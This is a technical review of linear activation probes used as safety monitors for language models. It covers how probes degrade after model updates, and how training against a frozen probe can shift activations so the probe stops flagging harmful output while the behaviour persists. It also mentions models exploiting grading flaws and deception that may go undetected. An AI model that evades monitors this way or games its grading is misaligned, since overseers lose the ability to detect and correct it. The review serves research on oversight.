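There is little direct evidence on how a probe and its student respond to the same shift. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) comes closest, reporting that reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters learned to state the scores of linear probes on their activations just before the answer. The students stated calibrated confidence on factual questions, and a question-level version of the method did even better outside the training domain. Neither the probe nor the student detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently,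 as one would expect if the student inherits the probe's blind spots. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the probe's ranking carried over but its probabilities did not.

The other studies of probe-trained students cover less of the question. *Making LLMs Say What They Know* reports that its students still discriminated well on two new question sets, but that alone doesn't show how much of the probe's performance they kept on those sets. On new data, Kale compared the student with a directly trained probe instead of its teacher, and neither the student nor that probe was usable across subjects. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in live confidence probes, which generalise fairly well to new question sets in the same domain but not consistently to other domains.

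The nearest evidence on long-term drift comes from another field. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) follows students of two teacher networks over a year of changing traffic. Even the scores of a student trained without a teacher correlated with both teachers' scores, at 0.749 and 0.707, so a high correlation does not prove that a student has learned anything specific to its teacher. Relative to that baseline, one student of the second teacher leaned towards its own teacher in all 18 test periods, while a student of the first did so clearly in only nine.

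How much of the teacher's pattern reached the student depended on the distillation temperature, a divisor that softens the teacher's outputs before training. At the temperature that gave the best accuracy, none of the pattern reached the student. If probe distillation works similarly, tuning a student only for accuracy could produce a good classifier that behaves quite differently from the probe on new inputs. The study did not find that distilled students relied more on an obvious shortcut in the data.

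### Fine-tuning, quantization and stale probes

Routine updates to a model can also make a probe unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then ran the same probes unchanged after twelve kinds of update. The probes covered four tasks: harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations and the XSTest prompts. Some updates were forms of quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The rest added LoRA adapters trained for other purposes, such as following instructions or rewriting text to remove personal data.

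| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantization is meant to preserve the model's outputs and seems to leave its activations nearly unchanged, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change the model. Merging the adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the weight change rather than from how the software applies it.

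The damage also varied by task. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-data probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 8% of the XSTest probes. AUROC can understate how much detection worsens in practice. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

### Successors that rotate the activations

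Much heavier training can do less harm to a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tests base-model probes on two kinds of successor in four model families. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model. The teacher in this distillation was a language model, not a probe. The unadjusted probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the reasoning models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. On OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

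The activations had still moved. In each model, the paper measures the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. This direction rotated by 31 to 35 degrees in the reasoning models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by comparable amounts in the reasoning models.

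A simple model shows why such a rotation need not ruin a probe. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, with centres d standard deviations apart. A probe whose direction is off by an angle θ sees a separation of d·cos θ, and its AUROC is

AUROC = Φ(d·cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2, a rotation of 30 degrees reduces the separation by 13% but the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89. The actual probes did better than this model predicts. On the reasoning models they kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, against a prediction of 82% to 86%. Real clouds aren't round, and a probe ignores any movement perpendicular to w.

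The old threshold can fail even when AUROC is stable. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

These results look more encouraging than Duan's, but the choice of task may explain much of the difference. The transferred probes were trained on XSTest, which was also the basis of Duan's most stable monitor. The successor study also selected the best layer for each probe, while Duan tested six fixed layers. A probe for personal data may stop working after the same change of model.

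### Realigning a probe without labels

Information that a stale probe no longer finds is often still in the activations. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In most cases even retraining was unnecessary. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fitted a map A that turns new activations into approximations of the old ones. The original probe then computes

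s = w·(A h′) + b

In a test of 216 combinations of model, task, layer and update, 105 needed no repair, and this method repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or reached an AUROC above 0.70, which is a modest standard. But the personal-data probes, which had degraded most, returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The method needs activations from the old model, so the developer must save some or keep that model available.

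A similar approach can transfer probes between unrelated models. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) trained a shared activation space for four models, with an encoder and a decoder for each. They fitted probes for nine properties, such as toxicity and refusal, in the shared space. They then connected a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only its encoder and decoder on unlabelled text. The unchanged probes had an average AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo, against 0.966 on the original four. The one sizeable loss was for social bias, where the AUROC was 0.853 on OLMo and at least 0.956 on the other models. Some models can't join the shared space. In a preliminary matching test, candidates scored either above 90% or below 5%, and Kim and colleagues kept only those in the first group.

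### Relative representations

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map by describing each activation through its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For an activation u and an anchor's activation a, the angle is

arccos(u·a / (|u| |a|))

With 600 anchors, each text is represented as a list of 600 angles, regardless of the model's width. This list is the text's relative representation, and a probe can be trained on it just as on the activation.

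Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, with two anchors at 0 and 90 degrees and a new text at 30 degrees, so the text's angles to the anchors are 30 and 60 degrees. If an update rotates every activation by 50 degrees, the anchors move to 50 and 140 degrees and the text to 80 degrees, but its angles to the anchors are still 30 and 60 degrees. A probe that takes these angles as input gives the same score as before. The method can't compensate for changes that bring some texts closer together and push others apart.

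Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers before computing the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models. Moving the probe to a new model takes one pass over the anchors, with no labels needed. They tested the method on probes trained on Llama-Guard's labels for whether a model's response was unsafe, using prompts from BeaverTails and ToxicChat.

| AUROC | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
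|---|---|---|
| Standard probe trained on the same model | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Relative probe trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Relative probe moved between the six original models | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| Moved to OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Moved to Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| Moved to GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Relative representations made probes portable among the original six models, with a moderate loss in performance. Standard probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though the two models' activations have the same length. With relative representations, portability was still poor for two of the three outside models. The BeaverTails figures for these models are noisy because at most 4.8% of their responses were unsafe.

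A probe can fail to transfer even when the new model contains the relevant information. A probe that predicted whether mathematics solutions would be correct scored 0.524 when moved to GPT-OSS, although a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.785. An operator therefore needs at least some labelled cases from the new model to check a transferred probe. Transfer is harder when the inputs change too. The AUROC was 0.651 when the model changed and the data changed from BeaverTails to ToxicChat.

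Relative probes may be a good default for smaller changes. When Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment on two Qwen models, relative probes withstood quantization and fine-tuning better than standard probes did.

### Keeping each monitor current

The three kinds of monitor need different work after a model update.

| Monitor | Immediate effect of the update | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Live probe | Reads changed activations and may misjudge them | Realign with unlabelled text, or refit with labels |
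| Adapter | Works on changed weights and states | Retrain, with new teacher scores if needed |
| Text classifier | Gives the same score for the same text | None to keep running; retrain if the property has changed |

Refitting a probe takes little computation, but the labels can be expensive. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how many labels a probe needs for models of different sizes. For a probe that reads all layers of a Qwen2.5 model and judges whether a statement is true, they found that the error, 1 − AUROC, approximately follows

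E = F + (0.5 − F) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), with F = 0.15 · N^−0.22

Here N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels and F is the lowest error that adding labels can achieve. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.86 with 10,000. For a model with 72 billion, it gives 0.82 and 0.92, so larger models need fewer labels to reach the same AUROC. The formula is off by 0.03 on average. The task is deliberately hard because each true statement has a false twin that differs only in the answer, so many monitoring tasks should need fewer labels.

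Retraining an adapter takes a fine-tuning run and a new evaluation. If the teacher scores measure a property of the model, such as its chance of answering correctly, the engineer must first repair the probe and score a new set of answers, so distillation adds to the work of maintaining the probe instead of replacing it. If the scores measure only a property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, the engineer can reuse the old scores. An old adapter may load without an error on a newer model with the same architecture, but none of these experiments measured how accurate its predictions would be.

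If the property being detected belongs to the text, a text classifier needs the least work when the model changes. Bakker and Louizos's test uses Llama-Guard's verdicts as the labels, so Llama-Guard would lose no accuracy on that test in the move to a new model. The transferred probes take less compute to run but are less accurate when measured against those labels.

A distilled classifier's stability across model updates becomes a weakness when it predicts a property of the model, such as how often its answers are correct. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of medical question correctly 40% of the time, and a text classifier trained on its probe's outputs learns to give those questions a confidence of 0.4. The developer then releases a successor that answers 80% of them correctly. The classifier still gives 0.4, and a check for unusual inputs would not reveal the error because the questions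 look the same as before. The operator can find it only by grading a sample of the new model's answers or by comparing the classifier with a probe refitted to the new model.

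## Training a model on the scores of its own probe

An engineer can use a probe's scores to train a model either to report a judgement, as Cacioli did with confidence, or to behave differently. A model that has learned to report its harmfulness score can still write a harmful answer and rate it as harmful. A model trained to lower the score should stop writing such answers, but this training builds the signal into the model's behaviour without giving the operator a judgement to read.

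The two kinds of training also affect the activations differently. A reporting student minimises the mismatch between its stated value p and a recorded teacher score s, for example (p − s)². The recorded score is a fixed number, so moving the activations that produced it does not reduce the loss. Training for behaviour minimises the score itself,

w·h(θ) + b

where θ stands for the weights in training. The score falls if the model stops the behaviour that the probe detects. It also falls if the activations move while the behaviour stays the same, and the probe then no longer measures what it used to. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

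### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two entries, and is (1, 1) for harmful text and (−1, −1) for harmless text. The probe reads only the first entry, so w = (1, 0) and b = 0, and it flags scores above 0. The training loss for each token is

max(0, 1 + w·h)

which is zero once the score is −1 or lower. Where the loss is positive, its gradient with respect to h is w. Gradient descent therefore pushes the activation along −w, which lowers the first entry and leaves the second alone. The table shows two possible results.

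| | Harmful text | Harmless text | Probe's scores | Probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 and −1 | 1 |
| Only harmful activations move | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1 and −1 | 0.5 |
| All activations move | (−1, 1) | (−3, −1) | −1 and −3 | 1 |

Either way, the loss is now zero and the probe flags nothing. But the second entry is still 1 for harmful text and −1 for harmless text, so a new probe with w = (0, 1) separates them perfectly. If the later layers use the second entry to determine the model's answers, those answers have not changed. When all the activations move together, the old probe still ranks the texts correctly, and lowering its threshold to −2 would fix it.

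### Frozen and updated harmfulness probes

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found this kind of shift in real models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports the same design in more detail. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B without its usual refusal behaviour. At each training step, the model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and a probe at layer 19 scores every token of the answers. The optimiser then adjusts a LoRA adapter to minimise

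L = L_probe + β · KL(p_original ‖ p_trained)

L_probe is the loss from the example above, averaged over tokens. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's on ordinary, harmless instructions. It keeps the model close to its original behaviour, since a model that answered everything with gibberish might also get low harmfulness scores.

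The study compares three ways of handling the probe. The first freezes the probe at its initial weights. The other two refit it after each step to the current model's activations on 1,500 labelled answers, starting either from the probe's previous weights or from scratch. The researchers test a linear probe and a non-linear detector with 16 boundaries, which flags a token that crosses any of them. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers to 40 requests, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

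| | Mistral, linear | Mistral, non-linear | Llama, linear | Llama, non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Refitted from previous weights | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Training against a frozen probe brought the loss to zero but left most of the harmful behaviour in place. Scores for harmful and harmless answers fell together, as in the last row of the two-dimensional example. Refitting the probe to the changed activations prevents such a shift from keeping the loss low. The choice between the two kinds of refitting seems to matter much less than whether the probe is refitted at all. In a separate evaluation in the same paper, one of the Llama models scored 0.35 instead of 0.22 on the same 40 requests, so small differences in the table mean little.

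The researchers chose a version of each model that kept at least 95% of its original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Even so, the answers to harmful requests were often strange. The models trained with continuously updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. They often reinterpreted the request instead, and one answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for "bomb" chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text such as an endless list of numbers. The loss penalises activations that look harmful but does not specify what a good answer is.

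Honesty training had better side effects. When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty, the share of answers that stayed consistent with the model's stated beliefs under pressure rose from 47% to 63–75%, depending on the detector. The answers stayed coherent and typically corrected the false premise.

Harmfulness remained easy to detect from the activations after training. A fresh linear probe had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 on the trained models, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the originals. However, when the researchers refitted the training probe from scratch at every step, harmfulness became harder to detect in some later layers. The main test also used existing answers that the trained models had not written. It therefore shows that these models still distinguish harmful from harmless text when they read it, but not that a probe would catch harm in their own answers.

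The new behaviour was fragile. After further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness score of one trained Llama model rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama model, with its ordinary safety training, stayed at about 0.12. An engineer can often refit a live probe with little compute after an update, but restoring lost behaviour takes another round of training.

### Toxicity and preference pairs

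An engineer can also use a probe to choose training examples, without passing a gradient through it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared this approach with a direct penalty on the probe's score. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments.

For the first method, the model writes five responses to each comment, and the probe picks the least toxic as the preferred answer y⁺ and the most toxic as the rejected answer y⁻. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

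−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer and π₀ is the original model's probability. This makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. As a baseline, a text classifier picked the pairs instead.

The direct method fine-tunes the model on toxic comments and adds a frozen probe's toxicity probability to the usual language-modelling loss. It is meant for developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. Wehner and Fritz tried each method with one probe and with ten. They then measured the AUROC of held-out probes, which existed before training but were not used in it, and of fresh probes fitted to the trained model.

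| Training | Toxic responses | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

The original model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time. DPO reduced that rate substantially with either kind of judge, while the direct penalty prevented only a small part of the increase caused by toxic training text. This fits the harmfulness study, where gradients through a frozen probe also changed behaviour relatively little.

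Fresh probes still detected toxicity after all the probe-based training. Wehner and Fritz conclude that ensembles of probes are largely unnecessary when an engineer can retrain a probe afterwards. They argue that a penalty lowers all the scores but mostly preserves their order, so a new threshold restores much of the lost accuracy. In fine-tuning, ten probes did no better than one, which supports their conclusion. The DPO results are less clear, because training with ten probes left toxicity easier to detect than training with one, and fresh probes did slightly worse than existing held-out probes.

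Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on probe scores preserves detectability because the model has to keep the features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. A simpler explanation is that the probe scores the answers once, before training, and the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of those answers, so moving the activations cannot change which answer is preferred. This doesn't explain why training on pairs from a text classifier damaged the probes more, but each method had only one training run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 comments.

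The ten probes also show that data can determine a probe's direction only loosely. They were trained on different samples of the same data, yet the average cosine similarity between their weight vectors was only 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. In the harmfulness study, the refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. Some of that rotation may have the same cause, so it isn't a reliable measure of how far the harmfulness feature moved.

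### Rewards from a frozen copy

Reinforcement learning can instead use a probe on a separate, frozen model. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a model learns to write training tasks, and a probe estimates how useful each task would be from the activations of a frozen reference model reading it. The score doesn't depend on the trained model's own activations, so that model can raise its reward only by writing different text. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar design to check responses against a list of criteria, and the labels for its probe cost about $2.43.

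This design gives up native access for a more stable score. Like a text classifier, it works better for properties of the text than for properties of the trained model, such as whether that model believes what it writes.

An accurate probe can still be useless as a reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* reports that some probes classified held-out examples well but gave nearly the same score to every task the model was writing at the time. Reinforcement learning needs differences between scores, so these probes provided almost no signal. The paper therefore also measures the variance of the reward on the model's own tasks before training.

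### One probe for training and live use

*Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison between training on a probe's judgements and running the probe live. It studies tool calls, in which a model calls other software and has to fill in the parameters correctly. A linear probe reads the activation just before the model writes a parameter value and estimates whether the value will be right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.914 for the model's token log-probabilities.

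To use the probe in training, Yu and colleagues first fine-tune a model on a small set of labelled calls. This model then writes seven candidate calls for each unlabelled instruction, and the probe scores every parameter. The researchers keep the candidate with the highest average score if that score exceeds a threshold, usually 0.9. They then fine-tune the original model on the labelled calls and the candidates they kept.

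Across five models and seven datasets, fine-tuning on the labelled calls alone got 51.6% of calls exactly right. Adding all the model's own answers raised this to 53.9%, and adding only those that passed the probe raised it to 59.6%. Filtering by log-probability or by agreement between candidates gave worse results than using no extra answers.

In live use, the model typically writes 13 candidates, and the software uses the probe's scores to choose or assemble the final call. This reranking added an average of 4.2 percentage points in models without fine-tuning and 4.6 points after filtered training. The averages cover different sets of models, but four model-dataset pairs appear in both. The table shows the share of calls that were exactly right for these pairs, averaged where there were several training runs.

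| Model and dataset | Neither | Live reranking | Filtered training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ParamBench | 31.7% | 37.0% | 28.5% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, ParamBench | 26.3% | 32.7% | 35.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, ComplexFuncBench | 35.6% | 36.6% | 42.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, ComplexFuncBench | 36.6% | 38.3% | 41.8% | 43.0% |

On average, live reranking added 3.6 points, filtered training added 4.5, and the two together added 7.8. Reranking still added 3.3 points after filtered training, so training on the probe's choices did not make the live probe redundant. The comparison is imperfect because filtered training also uses the labelled calls, which account for part of its gain. Results vary a lot between runs. On ParamBench, a set of calls to cloud-networking software, the trained versions of Qwen3-8B ranged from 24.6% to 33.8%, and on average they did worse than the untrained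 model.

Some of the live gain may not need a probe. The reranking software can also drop a parameter that few candidates include, and this step uses no activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a probe picked a right answer from four candidates in 34 of 39 cases. Random choice would be expected to succeed in 23. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, succeeded in 35. Yu and colleagues found that ranking by log-probability made one model worse, but they do not report a test of surface features.

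Goodfire found a similar pattern in *Features as Rewards* (2026), which used probe scores as rewards to train a model to make fewer false claims. The paper presents the probes as a cheaper alternative to an external judge. After training, the model made 31% fewer false claims without live intervention. The untrained model achieved a comparable reduction with live monitoring and corrections. Adding live corrections to the trained model and choosing the best of 32 samples each time raised the reduction to 58%. In both studies, an operator who switched off the live probe after training would have lost a substantial part of the benefit.

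### Keeping a probe out of training

Nanda (2026) argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* that developers should study this kind of training instead of treating it as forbidden. All training optimises some stand-in for good behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as a target but not activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify through activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. The harmfulness study offers some support. DPO with 750 pairs of answers left Mistral with a harmfulness score of 0.15, while training on the scores of a continuously updated linear probe, itself trained on the same number of answers of each kind, left it with 0.06.

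The argument against training on a probe's scores is that the probe is more valuable as an independent check. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 essay, gives the example of a developer whose training produces an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals, 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

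Suppose the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to do so. All 100 models may then pass, in which case a model that passes still has only the original 10% chance of being aligned. Keeping the test out of training takes more training runs, however, because only 18 models in 100 pass. The developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that does.

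The essay acknowledges that the benefit depends on how common aligned models are and how much more likely they are to pass than misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%. One commenter adds that training methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another may not help. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that developers have many imperfect measures of alignment and should train on some and reserve others. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* likewise considers training on one monitoring method a reasonable trade-off if other reliable methods are kept out of training.

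A second probe for the same property, held out of training, is only partly independent of the first. Suppose the two probes have weight vectors of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.25, the average for Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes. If training moves every activation by 2 units against the first probe's direction, that probe's score falls by 2 and the second probe's score falls by 0.5. The second probe would still rank cases correctly after this shift, but its threshold might need adjusting. A monitor that uses a different method or source of labels should be more independent.

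Researchers also disagree about refitting probes during training. Nanda considers it riskier than using a frozen probe, because repeated refitting pushes the model to become hard to probe at all. After training with a frozen probe, an engineer can probably still fit a new one. Yet in the harmfulness study, refitting made the training work, and fresh probes still performed well at the end. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the runs lasted at most 50 steps and used an anchor to the original model. Developers train large models for far longer, and the decline in some later layers is the kind of change Nanda expects.

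Errors in the probe can also harm the model's other abilities. *Steering RL Training* compares monitors, including a probe, that penalise or discard samples in which a model exploits flaws in its grading. Less accurate monitors still reduced this behaviour but tended to make the model worse at coding. A live probe's false alarms don't change the model, and an operator can correct them by moving the threshold.

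Engineers can refit a probe only if they have labels from another source. Harmfulness and toxicity are visible in text, so the researchers could see when training had failed and label answers for a fresh probe. Deception may not be visible there. Without independent labels, an operator who sees the loss reach zero can't tell whether the model has stopped deceiving or the probe has stopped detecting deception.

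## Auditability of a probe and of a trained student

When a monitor blocks a harmless request or misses an attack, someone has to find out why. A monitor is auditable if that person can reproduce the decision, trace it to a cause, and tell whether the monitor has changed since. Probes seem easier to audit than adapters because they are much smaller. Researchers do not appear to have run the same audit on a probe and the student distilled from it, so the comparison is based on how each kind of monitor works and on separate studies of each.

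### What a probe leaves to inspect

An operator has to store very little to preserve a linear probe. Those in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* consist of a layer number, a pooling rule (the average over the last eight tokens), the weights w_j, a constant b, and a mean m_j and standard deviation d_j for each entry of the activation. The score is

s = Σ w_j (h_j − m_j)/d_j + b

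The means and deviations are fixed, so the operator can fold them into weights v_j = w_j/d_j and a constant c, which gives s = v·h + c. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe is then 4,097 numbers plus a threshold.

An auditor who has the saved activation can reproduce the probe's score with one dot product. Without it, the auditor must rerun the model on the exact text, and small software details can affect the score. For example, the library used in that paper normalises the last layer's activations before returning them, but not those of earlier layers. Another program could therefore return a different vector for the same layer number.

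The score also splits exactly into parts. If the probe averages over tokens, each token contributes its own share. Each activation is a running total over layers, so the auditor can calculate how much each layer added to the score. But a token's activation contains information from earlier words, so a high score at one token does not prove that the word there caused it. To test that, the auditor has to replace the word and run the text again.

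To test whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, the auditor can remove it from the activation,

h′ = h − (v·h / |v|ÂČ) v

or add a multiple of v, and see whether the model's answer changes. The test often fails even when the probe detects well. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compares the direction that best detects a behaviour with the one that best controls it. The angle between them was near 0 degrees for the format of an answer but about 83 degrees for hallucination. At 83 degrees, a push of 1 along the detecting direction moves the activation only 0.12 along the controlling one. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) likewise reports that pushing activations along a hallucination probe's direction corrected no errors. In such cases the auditor can explain the flag but not the behaviour.

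*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) describes probes restricted to directions that strongly affect later layers. These probes controlled behaviour much better than ordinary probes, but their median detection accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes.

### What a student leaves to inspect

An auditor can also reproduce an adapter's verdict if the operator has kept the adapter, the model, the monitoring question and the full conversation. The auditor should compare token probabilities instead of sampled words, because sampled words can differ between runs.

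Tracing the verdict is harder. A rank-16 adapter that changes two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers has 8.4 million numbers, and none of them has a fixed meaning on its own. As *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains, for any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻Âč)(MA)

Two versions of an adapter can contain different numbers but change the model in exactly the same way. Rank-1 adapters mostly avoid this problem, since only the scale and sign of their two vectors can vary. They can still be hard to interpret. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), only 22% of the adapter components responded to one clear concept, about the same share as for ordinary neurons.

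*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports better results for very small adapters, each of which changed one matrix and had 22,528 parameters. About 89% of the descriptions generated from their weights named the planted theme, but only 21% named the target when it was a numeric code. Tools built for the original model may not help with larger adapters. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that one such tool could not reconstruct the activations of adapted models, so an auditor who relied on it could miss what the adapter had added.

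The auditor therefore has to run experiments to learn most of what an adapter does, for instance by editing the text or switching off the adapter in some layers. Cacioli's patching tests on probe-trained students were experiments of this kind.

A separate text classifier is the easiest student to rerun, because it needs only its own weights and the transcript. An auditor can change words in the transcript to see which ones affect the verdict, but cannot trace the verdict to anything in the monitored model's computation.

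| | Live probe | Adapter | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a decision | Saved activation, or a rerun of the model | Rerun of the model with the adapter | Rerun of the classifier |
| Trace it to a cause | Exact split by token and layer; edits to the text or activation | Edits to the text, activations or adapter | Edits to the text |
| Notice a change | Compare probe and model files | Compare adapter and model files, and the question | Compare classifier files |

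Comparing files shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. To find out, the operator can run every version on the same set of texts and compare the scores.

### Probes that detect vocabulary

An auditor can read all 4,097 numbers in a probe and still not know what it measures. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on held-out prompts from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%.

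The researchers then had a language model rewrite the harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their structure, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts, and 40% to 80% of the XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are harmless.

When Wang and colleagues reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned the phrasing of harmful prompts. But a probe that labels unfamiliar text as harmless would also score well on the reworded versions, which weakens this evidence. The probes may have been doing this, since they caught at most 43% of harmful prompts in a separate test on new collections.

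The training data probably explain much of the failure. The harmless examples were ordinary instructions, so a probe could separate the two groups without distinguishing a prompt about bombs from one about bread. When asked directly, the models correctly classified prompts from four of the collections at least 96% of the time. A student trained on these probes' scores could learn the shortcut even if its underlying model could classify the prompts correctly when asked.

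Probes do better when simple keywords can't separate the classes in the training data, as in XSTest. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the probes' AUROC on XSTest was 0.15 to 0.20 above that of the best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters. A classifier that counted single words scored 0.679, and prompt length alone scored 0.508. On OR-Bench, the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 across models.

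The size of the lead also depends on the task:

- For toxicity and jailbreaks, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 from word patterns alone. They did worse on sentiment, where "not bad" is praise.
- For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes beat a word-based classifier by 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC in Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama.
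- For judging what capabilities a request calls for, *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 queries with misleading wording. Probes were right 79% of the time and text-only classifiers about 62%.

If a word-count classifier matches a probe on varied data, an auditor may prefer the classifier because it is easier to audit. Each of its weights belongs to a visible word or phrase, so the auditor can explain a flag by listing the words that raised the score.

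### Text baselines and shuffled labels

An engineer can test whether a probe detects more than vocabulary by training a text-only classifier on the same examples and comparing the two on the same test set. The engineer should also compare them on a dataset from another source, because the gap between them on XSTest was a poor guide to the gap on OR-Bench.

A second control is to shuffle the labels at random, retrain the probe and test it on held-out examples. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and only 450 training prompts can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random, because it has more weights than examples. On held-out examples, the shuffled version should have an AUROC near 0.5. A result well above that suggests a fault in the procedure, such as using the test set to choose the best of 36 layers. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process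 video, reports a measured shuffled-label result beside every probe's AUROC.

One shuffle is not enough to judge a small difference. If an engineer runs K shuffles and r of them do at least as well as the real labels, the chance of such a result without any real signal is estimated as

p = (1 + r) / (1 + K)

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 20 shuffles, so the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Reaching 0.01 takes 99.

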